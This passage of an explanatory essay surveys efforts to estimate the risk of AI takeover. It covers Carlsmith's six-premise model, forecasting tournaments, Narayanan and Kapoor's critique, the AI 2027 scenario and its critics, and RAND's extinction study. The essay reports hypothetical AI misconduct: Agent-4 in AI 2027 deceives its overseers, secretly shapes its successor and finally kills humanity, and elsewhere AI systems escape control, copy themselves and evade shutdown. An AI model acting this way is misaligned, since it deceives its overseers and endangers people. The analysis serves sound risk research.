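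Karnofsky's estimate of the number of copies depends heavily on its inputs. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be 30 million of them, although he noted that Cotra's central assumptions, taken together, would give more copies than his. The assumption that the copies cooperate matters more. A population of AI systems can overpower humanity only if enough of them act together, including some that people are relying on for help, whereas a missile's range doesn't depend on its owner's intentions. Whether the systems would act together depends on their propensities, so Karnofsky's argument that AI could take over already includes an assumption about what AI would do.

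He thought anyone who accepted the argument should be worried before hearing any theory of why AI would attack, since very few things could end civilisation if they tried. This is a good reason to demand evidence of safety before building such systems, but it doesn't show how likely they are to attack. In his later overview of his AI essays on Cold Takes, he still lists this one among the key pieces and describes the danger as something that "could" happen if developers are neither careful nor lucky.

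### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), who also worked at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the probability of catastrophe by 2070. He divided the path to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what they could do with power over humans | 65% | 65% |
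| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
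| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The fifth premise comes closest to Karnofsky's question, and Carlsmith gave it only 40 percent, even in a world where misaligned AI had already done enormous damage. He did not assume that all AI systems would unite, and he expected people to respond to serious accidents with recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. Several nuclear accidents had similarly led countries to build fewer reactors. He was also unsure about the third premise, because developers might train out most of the tendency to seek power, and ordinary testing might reveal much of what remained.

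Carlsmith asked readers to hold his numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, which is still the figure in the published report. But the report keeps the original six probabilities, so readers cannot tell which premise he now found more likely.

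### The objection to multiplying

Nate Soares thought Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent was far too low. At the time, he led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of AI takeover. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) disputed several premises and also objected to the method. He argued that people who want to sound reasonably uncertain tend to put each step near 50 percent. Multiplying six such steps gives about 1.6 percent, while multiplying three gives 12.5 percent. Carlsmith's answer lay between the two, and Soares suspected that it came mainly from the number of steps.

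Soares also thought the steps were connected, because whatever makes the first few come true will probably make the rest more likely. A world that rushes to deploy doubtful AI systems, for instance, may also respond badly when they misbehave. He therefore thought the later probabilities should be very high. His own figures for a three-premise version were 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. His opinions were the same when he gave quick estimates for all six premises, but the longer list lowered the total to 69 percent.

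The same arithmetic can make survival look unlikely. Soares imagined someone who thinks humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and the research community is competent. If these conditions have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, multiplying them gives humanity a 22.5 percent chance of survival.

Carlsmith replied that some predictions really do require many things to happen, such as the prediction that you will win the lottery and then be hit by lightning while a shark eats you. He thought humanity might survive without all three of Soares's conditions, though he accepted that his fourth and fifth premises might be more closely linked than he had allowed. The three-premise version in his report, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, also came to about 5 percent. But he had chosen those probabilities to be consistent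 with the longer version, so the match is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote the takeover scenario AI 2027, shared some of Soares's concern. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he thought Carlsmith should have asked how humanity reaches a state where catastrophe is very unlikely, because asking only how it avoids catastrophe may bias readers towards low estimates. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argued that averages mislead when the uncertainty about each step spans several orders of magnitude, and arrived at a lower estimate of about 1.6 percent.

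Carlsmith and Soares had no record of past AI takeovers to show how closely the steps are linked.

### The persuasion tournament

Soares's 77 percent was about 15 times Carlsmith's 5 percent, and each figure was one person's judgment. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected judgments from many people. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The participants explained their probabilities and debated them for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

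The organisers released the first results in July 2023. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Part of the gap seems to come from disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecast, to above 1.5 percent, when they assumed it would exist by 2070, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

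Neither side persuaded the other much. Karger and colleagues thought this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed evidence methodically, but less so if they had sought support for their existing beliefs on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Consistent with the second possibility, the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried others were.

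Carlsmith's forecast covers any permanent loss of human power, while the tournament's forecasts cover only extinction. A takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless would count only toward Carlsmith's figure, so a forecaster could, without contradiction, give 10 percent to a permanent loss of power and 3 percent to extinction.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reported that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. This counts against low estimates of the risk that relied on slow progress. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate,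 and participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risk. So the results give little guidance on whether to believe 3 percent or 0.38 percent.

### Sceptics and the concerned

The organisers then brought together people who disagreed even more. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were concerned about AI. It published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff helped find the concerned participants. Over eight weeks the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

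| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the debate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the debate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

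The concerned group's forecasts moved only a little, and partly because of events outside the debate. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of those six said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

The groups barely differed on whether very capable AI would arrive this century. They disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be even for advanced AI to kill everyone, how well society would respond and how long all this would take. Their forecasts were close when they looked a thousand years ahead and included harms such as a halving of the population or widespread misery. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

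The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair's forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The institute illustrated such effects with a hypothetical sceptic whose forecast starts at 1 percent and who learns the answer to a question with a 20 percent chance of a "yes". A "yes" would raise the forecast to 3.37 percent, and a "no" would lower it to 0.41 percent.

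The two sides mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned side cared most about progress in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies, or to see AI systems actually seeking power in harmful ways. They gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, so a better version of Carlsmith's table would probably not have persuaded them.

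The institute also defined catastrophe in a way that means nobody alive today will see its forecast scored. To count, an event had to cause human extinction or keep the world's population below a million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

### Whether the numbers should guide policy

In July 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should ignore such figures. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, wrote that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, and that none works here:

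- Past cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but nothing that has happened before is much like extinction from AI.
- Theory. Astronomers can count small asteroid impacts and use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI and its regulation will develop.
- A track record. Forecasters who have often been right may deserve trust without explaining themselves, but only on similar questions, and accuracy on common events reveals almost nothing about accuracy on very rare ones.

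They supported the last point with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent, and so calls a one-in-a-million danger 10,000 times likelier than it is. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and their scores on those events differ only slightly under the usual scoring rules. With a floor of ε, telling them apart takes roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts under a logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ under a rule that squares the errors. For a floor of 1 percent, that is roughly 100 million and 1 trillion forecasts, respectively.

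Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out that the tournament's forecasts varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that most of the errors were overestimates, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They did not object to forecasts as research, but they thought a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by limiting the release of open AI models, should justify the restriction to them with more than a guess.

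Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus and had helped write up both of the institute's studies, called parts of this unfair. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argued that probabilities for rare or unprecedented events can be useful for policy. Stating them lets others track who has been right about AI progress, and they can be used alongside scenarios and other qualitative methods. Tracking who has been right does help with questions about the next few years, but the 2025 scoring suggests that it does not yet help with questions about extinction.

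Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, gave a better reason for publishing the forecasts in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Officials who hold hearings on AI risk are assuming that it is large enough to matter, but they rarely say how large they think it is. Publishing the forecasts at least makes those assumptions visible. Officials who decide to do nothing are also relying on an estimate, in their case a low one, whether or not they say so.

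### What remains without a probability

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments could turn to possibility estimates such as Karnofsky's, but these, like Cheney's one percent doctrine, give no way to choose among dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommended policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

In the scenarios in Karnofsky's essay, AI systems escape control through security holes in ordinary computer networks. Closing those holes would also stop human criminals, so it is worth doing even if no AI system ever tries to escape. An estimate of what could happen can therefore identify a weakness that is worth fixing because of dangers that are already familiar.

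Costly measures that would help only against takeover are different. Suppose that a measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and that extinction counts as a loss of $1,000 trillion, roughly a decade of world output and surely too low. (Both figures are invented.) The most it is worth paying is

probability of extinction × 1/10 × $1,000 trillion

| Probability without the measure | Worth paying up to |
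|---|---|
| 3 percent, the median AI expert | $3 trillion |
| 0.38 percent, the median superforecaster | $380 billion |
| One in a million | $100 million |

A measure costing $100 billion is worthwhile at either of the tournament's medians, so the experts and superforecasters could both support it without agreeing on the risk. Some sceptics in the follow-up study made a similar point, and one wrote that a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying warranted the same response as a 25 percent chance. But if the true figure is one in a million, the measure costs a thousand times what it is worth, and by Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning no track record could reveal the mistake.

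That uncertainty is not a reason for inaction either. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development was unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies should also help if the risk is high. Security work would probably help whether the risk is low or high, but it might not be enough on its own if the risk is high. A ban on open models might not help if the risk is low.

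Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor argued that to say a measure cuts the risk by a tenth, you have to know what the risk would be without it. This is simple for an asteroid, which will arrive whether or not anyone is watching. But companies already try to make their AI systems controllable, because customers want products that follow instructions, and a forecast of extinction by 2100 doesn't make clear how much of that work the forecaster assumed.

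## 2025 to 2026: Disputes over what AI takeover scenarios claim

Joe Carlsmith gave probabilities for six stages of an AI takeover but did not narrate one. In April 2025, five writers from the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story that runs from 2025 to 2030 and ends, in one of its two versions, with the death of almost everyone. The lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors included Eli Lifland, who had reviewed Carlsmith's report. Readers argued about the story for the next year and a half, often without agreeing on whether its authors expected these events or only thought they could happen.

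### The story

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. China steals one of them, Agent-2, in February 2027, and the race between the two countries tightens. In the AI Futures Project's timeline, OpenBrain has an AI better than the best human programmers in March 2027, one better than human AI researchers in August, and one far better than people at every cognitive task in December.

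Agent-4, the AI researcher, is misaligned. In training, OpenBrain could check whether Agent-4 had completed a task but often couldn't check whether it was honest, so Agent-4 came to value success and treat the rules as a nuisance. It secretly designs its successor to serve Agent-4's goals. An employee quits and leaks the warning signs to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

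In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. AI systems run a fast-growing robot economy, and the United States and China agree to merge their AIs without realising that both are misaligned. In mid-2030 the merged AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain spends a few months switching to a safer design and, with some luck, gets an AI that does what its makers intended.

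AI 2027 initially separates capability from propensity. In the scenario's January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped and wanted to. AI 2027 adds that the tests show only what Agent-2 is able to do, not whether it "would 'want' to do this". It later gives Agent-4 the motive as well, and the rest of the plot depends on that motive.

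### What the authors said it was

AI 2027 calls its story a "best guess" on its opening page and gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". It also calls the story "one of many possible futures". In November 2025 the authors added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that when they published, they had thought 2027 the most likely year for AI to reach human level across the board, but that their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, were somewhat later.

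The later dates had been in a supplement from the start. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic 2025) forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's median was 2030, and he gave an 80 percent chance to a range from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic, who was not an author of the story, had a median of 2028, and a group of three professional forecasters had a median of 2033. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

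Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would probably move more slowly. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Lifland said in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that they had wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail.

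These descriptions are consistent with one another. The scenario was its authors' best guess at the path, set in the most likely year, and it moved faster than most of them expected. But the title gives that year, while their median forecasts were in a supplement, where readers could miss them.

### A most likely year that is probably wrong

The year a forecaster considers most likely can be well before their median year, because the event could be delayed by decades but can't happen much before today. These invented figures illustrate this from the standpoint of early 2025.

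| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 16% | 46% |
| 2029 | 12% | 58% |
| 2030 to 2032 | 21% | 79% |
| Later or never | 21% | 100% |

The forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year but gives it only a 20 percent chance. The median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50 percent.

In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained of substantial errors in articles by the *Guardian* and others about its revised dates. Some had compared the old most likely year with a new median. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI had moved two years, from 2028 to 2030, but counting from the year in the title *AI 2027* would make the change seem like three.

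### A best guess that is improbable

The more detail a story has, the less likely it is that all of it will happen. Lifland told AXRP that they had forced themselves to choose specific goals for the AI, although he recalled giving those goals only about a 10 or 20 percent chance. He also thought it less than 50 percent likely that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, since sparing people would cost it so little. Suppose the chances are 20 percent for the year, 15 percent for the goals, 60 percent for the decision to keep racing and 45 percent for the killing. (The first and third are invented, and each assumes that the earlier parts have come true.) The chance of all four is

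0.20 × 0.15 × 0.60 × 0.45 ≈ 0.8 percent

The 0.8 percent figure doesn't yet account for the theft in February or the treaty with China. The story could still be a best guess, because any other story told in the same detail might be even less likely. The figure also doesn't imply that the chance of an AI takeover is 0.8 percent, since a takeover could come in 2031, from an AI with different goals, and leave most people alive.

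The timeline in *AI 2027* may be too fast because of how the scenario was written. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a reviewer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pointed out that it was written by repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step, which also leads people to underestimate how long a building project will take. Suppose a project has ten steps, and each has a 60 percent chance of taking one month and a 40 percent chance of taking four. A planner who picks the likelier duration for every step expects to finish in 10 months. The project would take 22 months on average, and the chance of finishing in 10 is about 0.6 percent.

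Lifland also pointed out that if a writer always chooses the most likely event, nothing surprising ever happens. A writer who goes month by month will always leave out an extraordinary event that has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, even though it has a 52 percent chance of happening at least once in two years. He thought the authors should perhaps have included more surprises, but expected that critics would then have seized on whichever ones they chose.

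### An objection to the dates

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model behind the dates. One version of it extrapolates the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Lifland and Jurkovic started from tasks of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They each gave a chance of 40 percent or more to a curve on which every doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. On that curve, the time needed for an infinite number of doublings is

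4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, AI could therefore do tasks of any length in under four years. As titotal pointed out, the curve gives the same date even if today's AI can only manage tasks lasting a nanosecond. A forecast that depends so little on what AI can do now needs strong evidence for the shape of its curve, and titotal found the evidence weak.

This objection is about likelihood. AI might still automate coding in 2027, but titotal thought the model gave little reason to expect it. Lifland accepted some of the technical criticisms but rejected titotal's view that such forecasting has little value. He had already moved the model's median from 2027 to 2029 after earlier feedback. The forecasters later reported a bug that had overstated how much AI helps with research and shifted the median by about nine months.

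### An objection to the AI's victory

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputed the AI's victory in *AI 2027* rather than the scenario's dates. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argued that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet *AI 2027* also forecast cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argued that a society capable of this should also be able to clean its indoor air, detect new viruses within hours and strengthen people's immune systems. He guessed that these measures might cut the spread of an airborne disease by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5, or 18 in total. If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, they would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out.

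Buterin was similarly hopeful about defending against hacking and persuasion. Programmers with good AI tools could find the flaws in their software before releasing it, and a person facing a manipulative AI could get advice from a slightly weaker AI. He did not think humanity would come through a biological war unharmed, but he thought a high chance of even partial failure might deter an already powerful AI from attacking.

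His argument concerns capability, but it doesn't show that an AI could never win. He conceded that his measures against disease would not stop tiny killer drones. Those measures also depend on the AI not controlling all the world's physical security, not being able to hack everyone's defences at once, and not dominating what people read and hear. The first condition fails in the race ending, because by 2030 both governments have handed control to misaligned AIs. Lifland thought the outcome was "overdetermined" by that point.

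The two men therefore disagree mainly about an earlier stage, when people decide how much to entrust to a single AI. Policy can change what they are likely to decide. Buterin wanted capable AI spread among many owners, so that no system would get far ahead of the rest.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had told governments in 2024 to ignore estimates of extinction risk, rejected the whole scenario. In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that also came out in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet. They argued that after a method is invented, companies still have to turn it into products and organisations have to change how they work, which usually takes decades. They expected people to keep control of AI during that time, partly because firms and regulators move most slowly on the riskiest uses. They wanted governments to make society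 more resilient instead of preparing for superintelligence.

This view is hard to test against *AI 2027* because the two works concern different places. The decisive events of *AI 2027* happen inside one company in 2027, so hospitals and banks could adopt AI slowly for years without contradicting it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a long delay between what AI can do in a laboratory and what people let it do elsewhere, which is compatible with a company automating all its coding. The two sides disagree about what follows if a company automates its research. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect the result to be powerful enough to overcome the usual delays, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence brings that much power.

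In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI", roughly the kind of AI in the story. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it came soon, and that it might not come this decade. They considered alignment an unsolved problem. They wanted AI companies to be more open, and governments to be able to detect a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

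So the two camps largely agree that strong AGI would be new and dangerous if it arrived in the next few years, but they disagree about how likely it is to arrive that soon.

### Later, then sooner

The AI Futures Project kept revising both the dates and the milestones in its forecasts. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" is the equivalent for research as a whole. In the table, "AGI" means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task.

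| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | Median 2028 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | Median 2030 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
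| November 2026 | All the forecasters | AGI | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, mainly because the group had changed how it modelled AI's contribution to AI research. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the dates were moving earlier again by April.

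The group also compared the story with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the story's pace. In August the AI Futures Project raised this estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. It also acknowledged some misses. For example, China starts to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026 in the story, but the group saw no sign of that.

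The biggest revision came on 10 November 2026. The testing group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, the modeled probability of this had been below 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's more aggressive settings.

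If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the story's dates will look very accurate, but that would not show that titotal was wrong about the original model, which the forecasters themselves had replaced. Their estimates moved several years later and then most of the way back within about 12 months, so the ranges they published were more informative than any single date.

The forecasts are also conditional. Since August 2026 the group has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. On 1 December, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt at an international deal. If such a pause happens, events in 2027 will not test the forecast. The Rumsfeld Commission's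 five-year estimate was also hard to test, because the five years ran from a decision that outsiders could not date. A long pause by the leading AI companies should be easier to observe than that decision was.

### A near certainty without a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares took the opposite approach in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. The title is the book's thesis, and "it" means a superintelligence made with anything like current methods. The book includes a story about how an AI might defeat humanity, but Yudkowsky and Soares present this as only one route and do not expect events to follow it.

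Yudkowsky and Soares are much surer of the outcome than of the steps leading to it, which is reasonable for some contests. A beginner playing a chess champion can be confident of losing without being able to predict any of the champion's moves. An objection like Buterin's to one kind of attack would not persuade Yudkowsky and Soares, because they would expect a superintelligence to find another. To change their minds, a critic would have to show that no attack is likely to work, or that the AI would not want to attack.

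Kokotajlo and his colleagues made detailed, dated predictions that they held loosely, and readers could start checking them within months. Yudkowsky and Soares firmly predicted that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. The decisive test would be to build one, which people who believe the prediction want nobody to do. Without that test, readers can only weigh the arguments that AI would want to attack and would win. Lifland also takes misaligned superintelligence very seriously, but he puts the chance of extinction below 50% if it takes over.

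### One claim in three forms

In *AI 2027*, AI overtakes human experts at every cognitive task by the end of 2027. The table shows three rewritten versions of that claim, with figures the forecasters gave later. The 15 months is Lifland's median, and the 50 percent is the midpoint of the November range.

| Form | The claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | AI could overtake top experts by the end of 2027 | An obstacle that no company could clear in time, such as a need for more chips than factories can make |
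| Conditional timeline | AI will overtake top experts about 15 months after it can fully automate coding | A company that automates coding, carries on at full speed and is still far from the goal years later |
| Probability | There is a 50 percent chance that AI will overtake top experts by the end of 2027 | Many similar forecasts that come true much more or less than half the time |

If 2027 ends and AI has not overtaken the experts, the first claim will not be refuted, because something that could have happened need not happen. Nor will the second if nobody has automated coding, or did so only in the autumn. Even 15 months after automation, the second claim would not be refuted, because a median leaves a 50 percent chance of taking longer. Lifland would need to name an outer limit to make it refutable. The result would count slightly against the 50 percent estimate. An estimate of 5 percent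 would have given that result a 95 percent chance rather than 50 percent, so the evidence would favour the lower estimate by a little less than two to one. If AI did overtake the experts by the end of 2027, the evidence would favour the 50 percent estimate by ten to one.

Subtracting one published date from another doesn't give the second claim. In an interview apparently recorded in early 2026, Lifland put his median for automated coding at about 2032 and his median for overtaking the experts at about 2035. Those medians are about three years apart, but his median for the gap itself was only about 15 months. Each stage has a small chance of taking very long, and adding the stages together pushes the later median back.

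Loose wording can make it unclear which form a writer intends. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), a survey of reactions to the METR report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted "potential takeover by AIs within 6-12 months". Without a probability, "potential" could mean anything from a remote danger to a likely event.

Kokotajlo had a similar argument with a reader in the comments on the AI Futures Project blog. The reader complained that he had "told everyone there's a year left", or maybe two, but was not acting as if he believed it. Kokotajlo called this uncharitable, because the authors had published probabilities spread over several years, with medians after 2027. The reader pointed to the project's announcement of an intelligence explosion in late 2027.

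The reader was attacking a prediction for a specific date, while Kokotajlo was defending a set of probabilities, and each was right about the text he had in mind. They could have made progress by discussing what to do about a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2027, which is roughly the probability Kokotajlo gave in early 2026.

### Scenario scrutiny

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project also asked advocates of AI policies to be more concrete by writing a plausible scenario in which their policy makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and whether each government and company is already doing whatever best serves its interests.

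The group criticises, among other things, the aim of beating China to AGI, because the slogan leaves out what the United States would do with its lead. If China were a year behind, the United States might sabotage China's programme, sell China access or simply enjoy faster growth until China caught up. Each choice leads to a different future, so advocates have to explain which one they mean.

The group found a gap in its own plans in the same way, while writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause before either has a superhuman coder. A robust agreement would need technology to check that neither side was cheating, and much of it did not exist. The group added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and changed its current policy priorities to match.

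The results depend on which scenario the policy is tested against. The group argued that making AI companies legally liable for harm would do little in the world of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain has a dangerous system and a Chinese rival is two months behind. It conceded that liability might work well against ordinary misuse, where courts would still exist to enforce it. Someone who considers the race unlikely has little reason to reject liability because it fails in that scenario.

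One reader objected that governments often act on ego or whim, so a scenario full of rational players could be misleading. Kokotajlo replied that he did not assume everyone was rational. He counted it against a plan if the plan depended on a major power acting against its own interests, but would accept such a plan if its author gave good reasons to expect that behaviour.

The group also warned that a scenario does not show which parts its author is sure of, and that people tend to judge an event more likely once they have imagined it in detail. Writing a plausible success story is therefore necessary but not enough on its own.

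Scenario scrutiny, like the red team that the Gates panel proposed, can reveal something everyone had overlooked, but it does not produce a probability. For modest policies, the group suggested also finding a scenario in which the policy matters, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much the author had to change the expected future to reach it. Without this added step, almost any policy would pass, since an inventive writer can usually think of some world in which it works.

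## 2025 to 2026: Assessing whether humans could lose control of AI

The AI Futures Project wrote a story with dates. During 2025 and 2026, research institutes, governments and AI companies also produced assessments to help officials decide what to prepare for if AI goes wrong. Most gave no probabilities. By late 2026, though, developers and government testers were publishing counts of how often an AI system misbehaved when it had the chance, a kind of evidence that missile analysts never had about North Korea.

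### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In 2025 researchers at RAND, which has long advised the US government on defence, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. One of them, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Vermeer was a sceptic who saw pandemics and nuclear war as "real, tangible concerns" and AI doom as less so. The team tried to defend the hypothesis that no scenario exists in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. People are numerous, adaptable and scattered across the planet, so even a weapon that killed most of them would leave many alive. But a single workable way to kill everyone would disprove the hypothesis.

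The team considered whether nuclear war, disease or deliberate changes to the climate could cause human extinction. Firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, even after the fallout and a nuclear winter. Disease was harder to rule out. A germ that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people would still leave 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. Several engineered germs released together might come closer to killing everyone, but they would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but the team could not rule out extinction from a mass release of industrial gases that trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide.

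ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that it would be possible but extremely difficult for AI to cause human extinction, and that pandemics are a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. An AI would have to aim at extinction, gain control of the physical systems involved, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep itself running after nobody was left to maintain its machines.

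The study's failure to rule out extinction does not make extinction likely, and Vermeer still thought it highly unlikely. The study also leaves out outcomes that are almost as bad. A nuclear war that killed 99 percent of humanity would be consistent with RAND's hypothesis, and so would an AI takeover that killed nobody. The study is most useful for finding bottlenecks. Somebody has to make the germs or gases, and governments can watch for that whether or not an AI is behind it.

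### Planning without the odds

Chorev and Predd (2025) argued in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that officials should prepare for an AI crisis without waiting to learn how likely one is. They pointed to the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, each of which upset an American president's plans. Policymakers had seen many of the underlying trends but mostly failed to plan for the hardest events those trends might produce. AI could bring a similar shock this decade, so they wanted officials to work out the likely trade-offs in advance, whatever those officials expected of the technology.

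The essay's title suggests a stronger position than the essay argues for, since having a plan for a bad outcome is a much smaller step than following Cheney's one percent doctrine. Its examples are all shocks that happened, but an official in 2000 could have listed many others that never did. That would be a serious objection to building an expensive defence against every possible shock, but it matters less for contingency plans, which are cheap.

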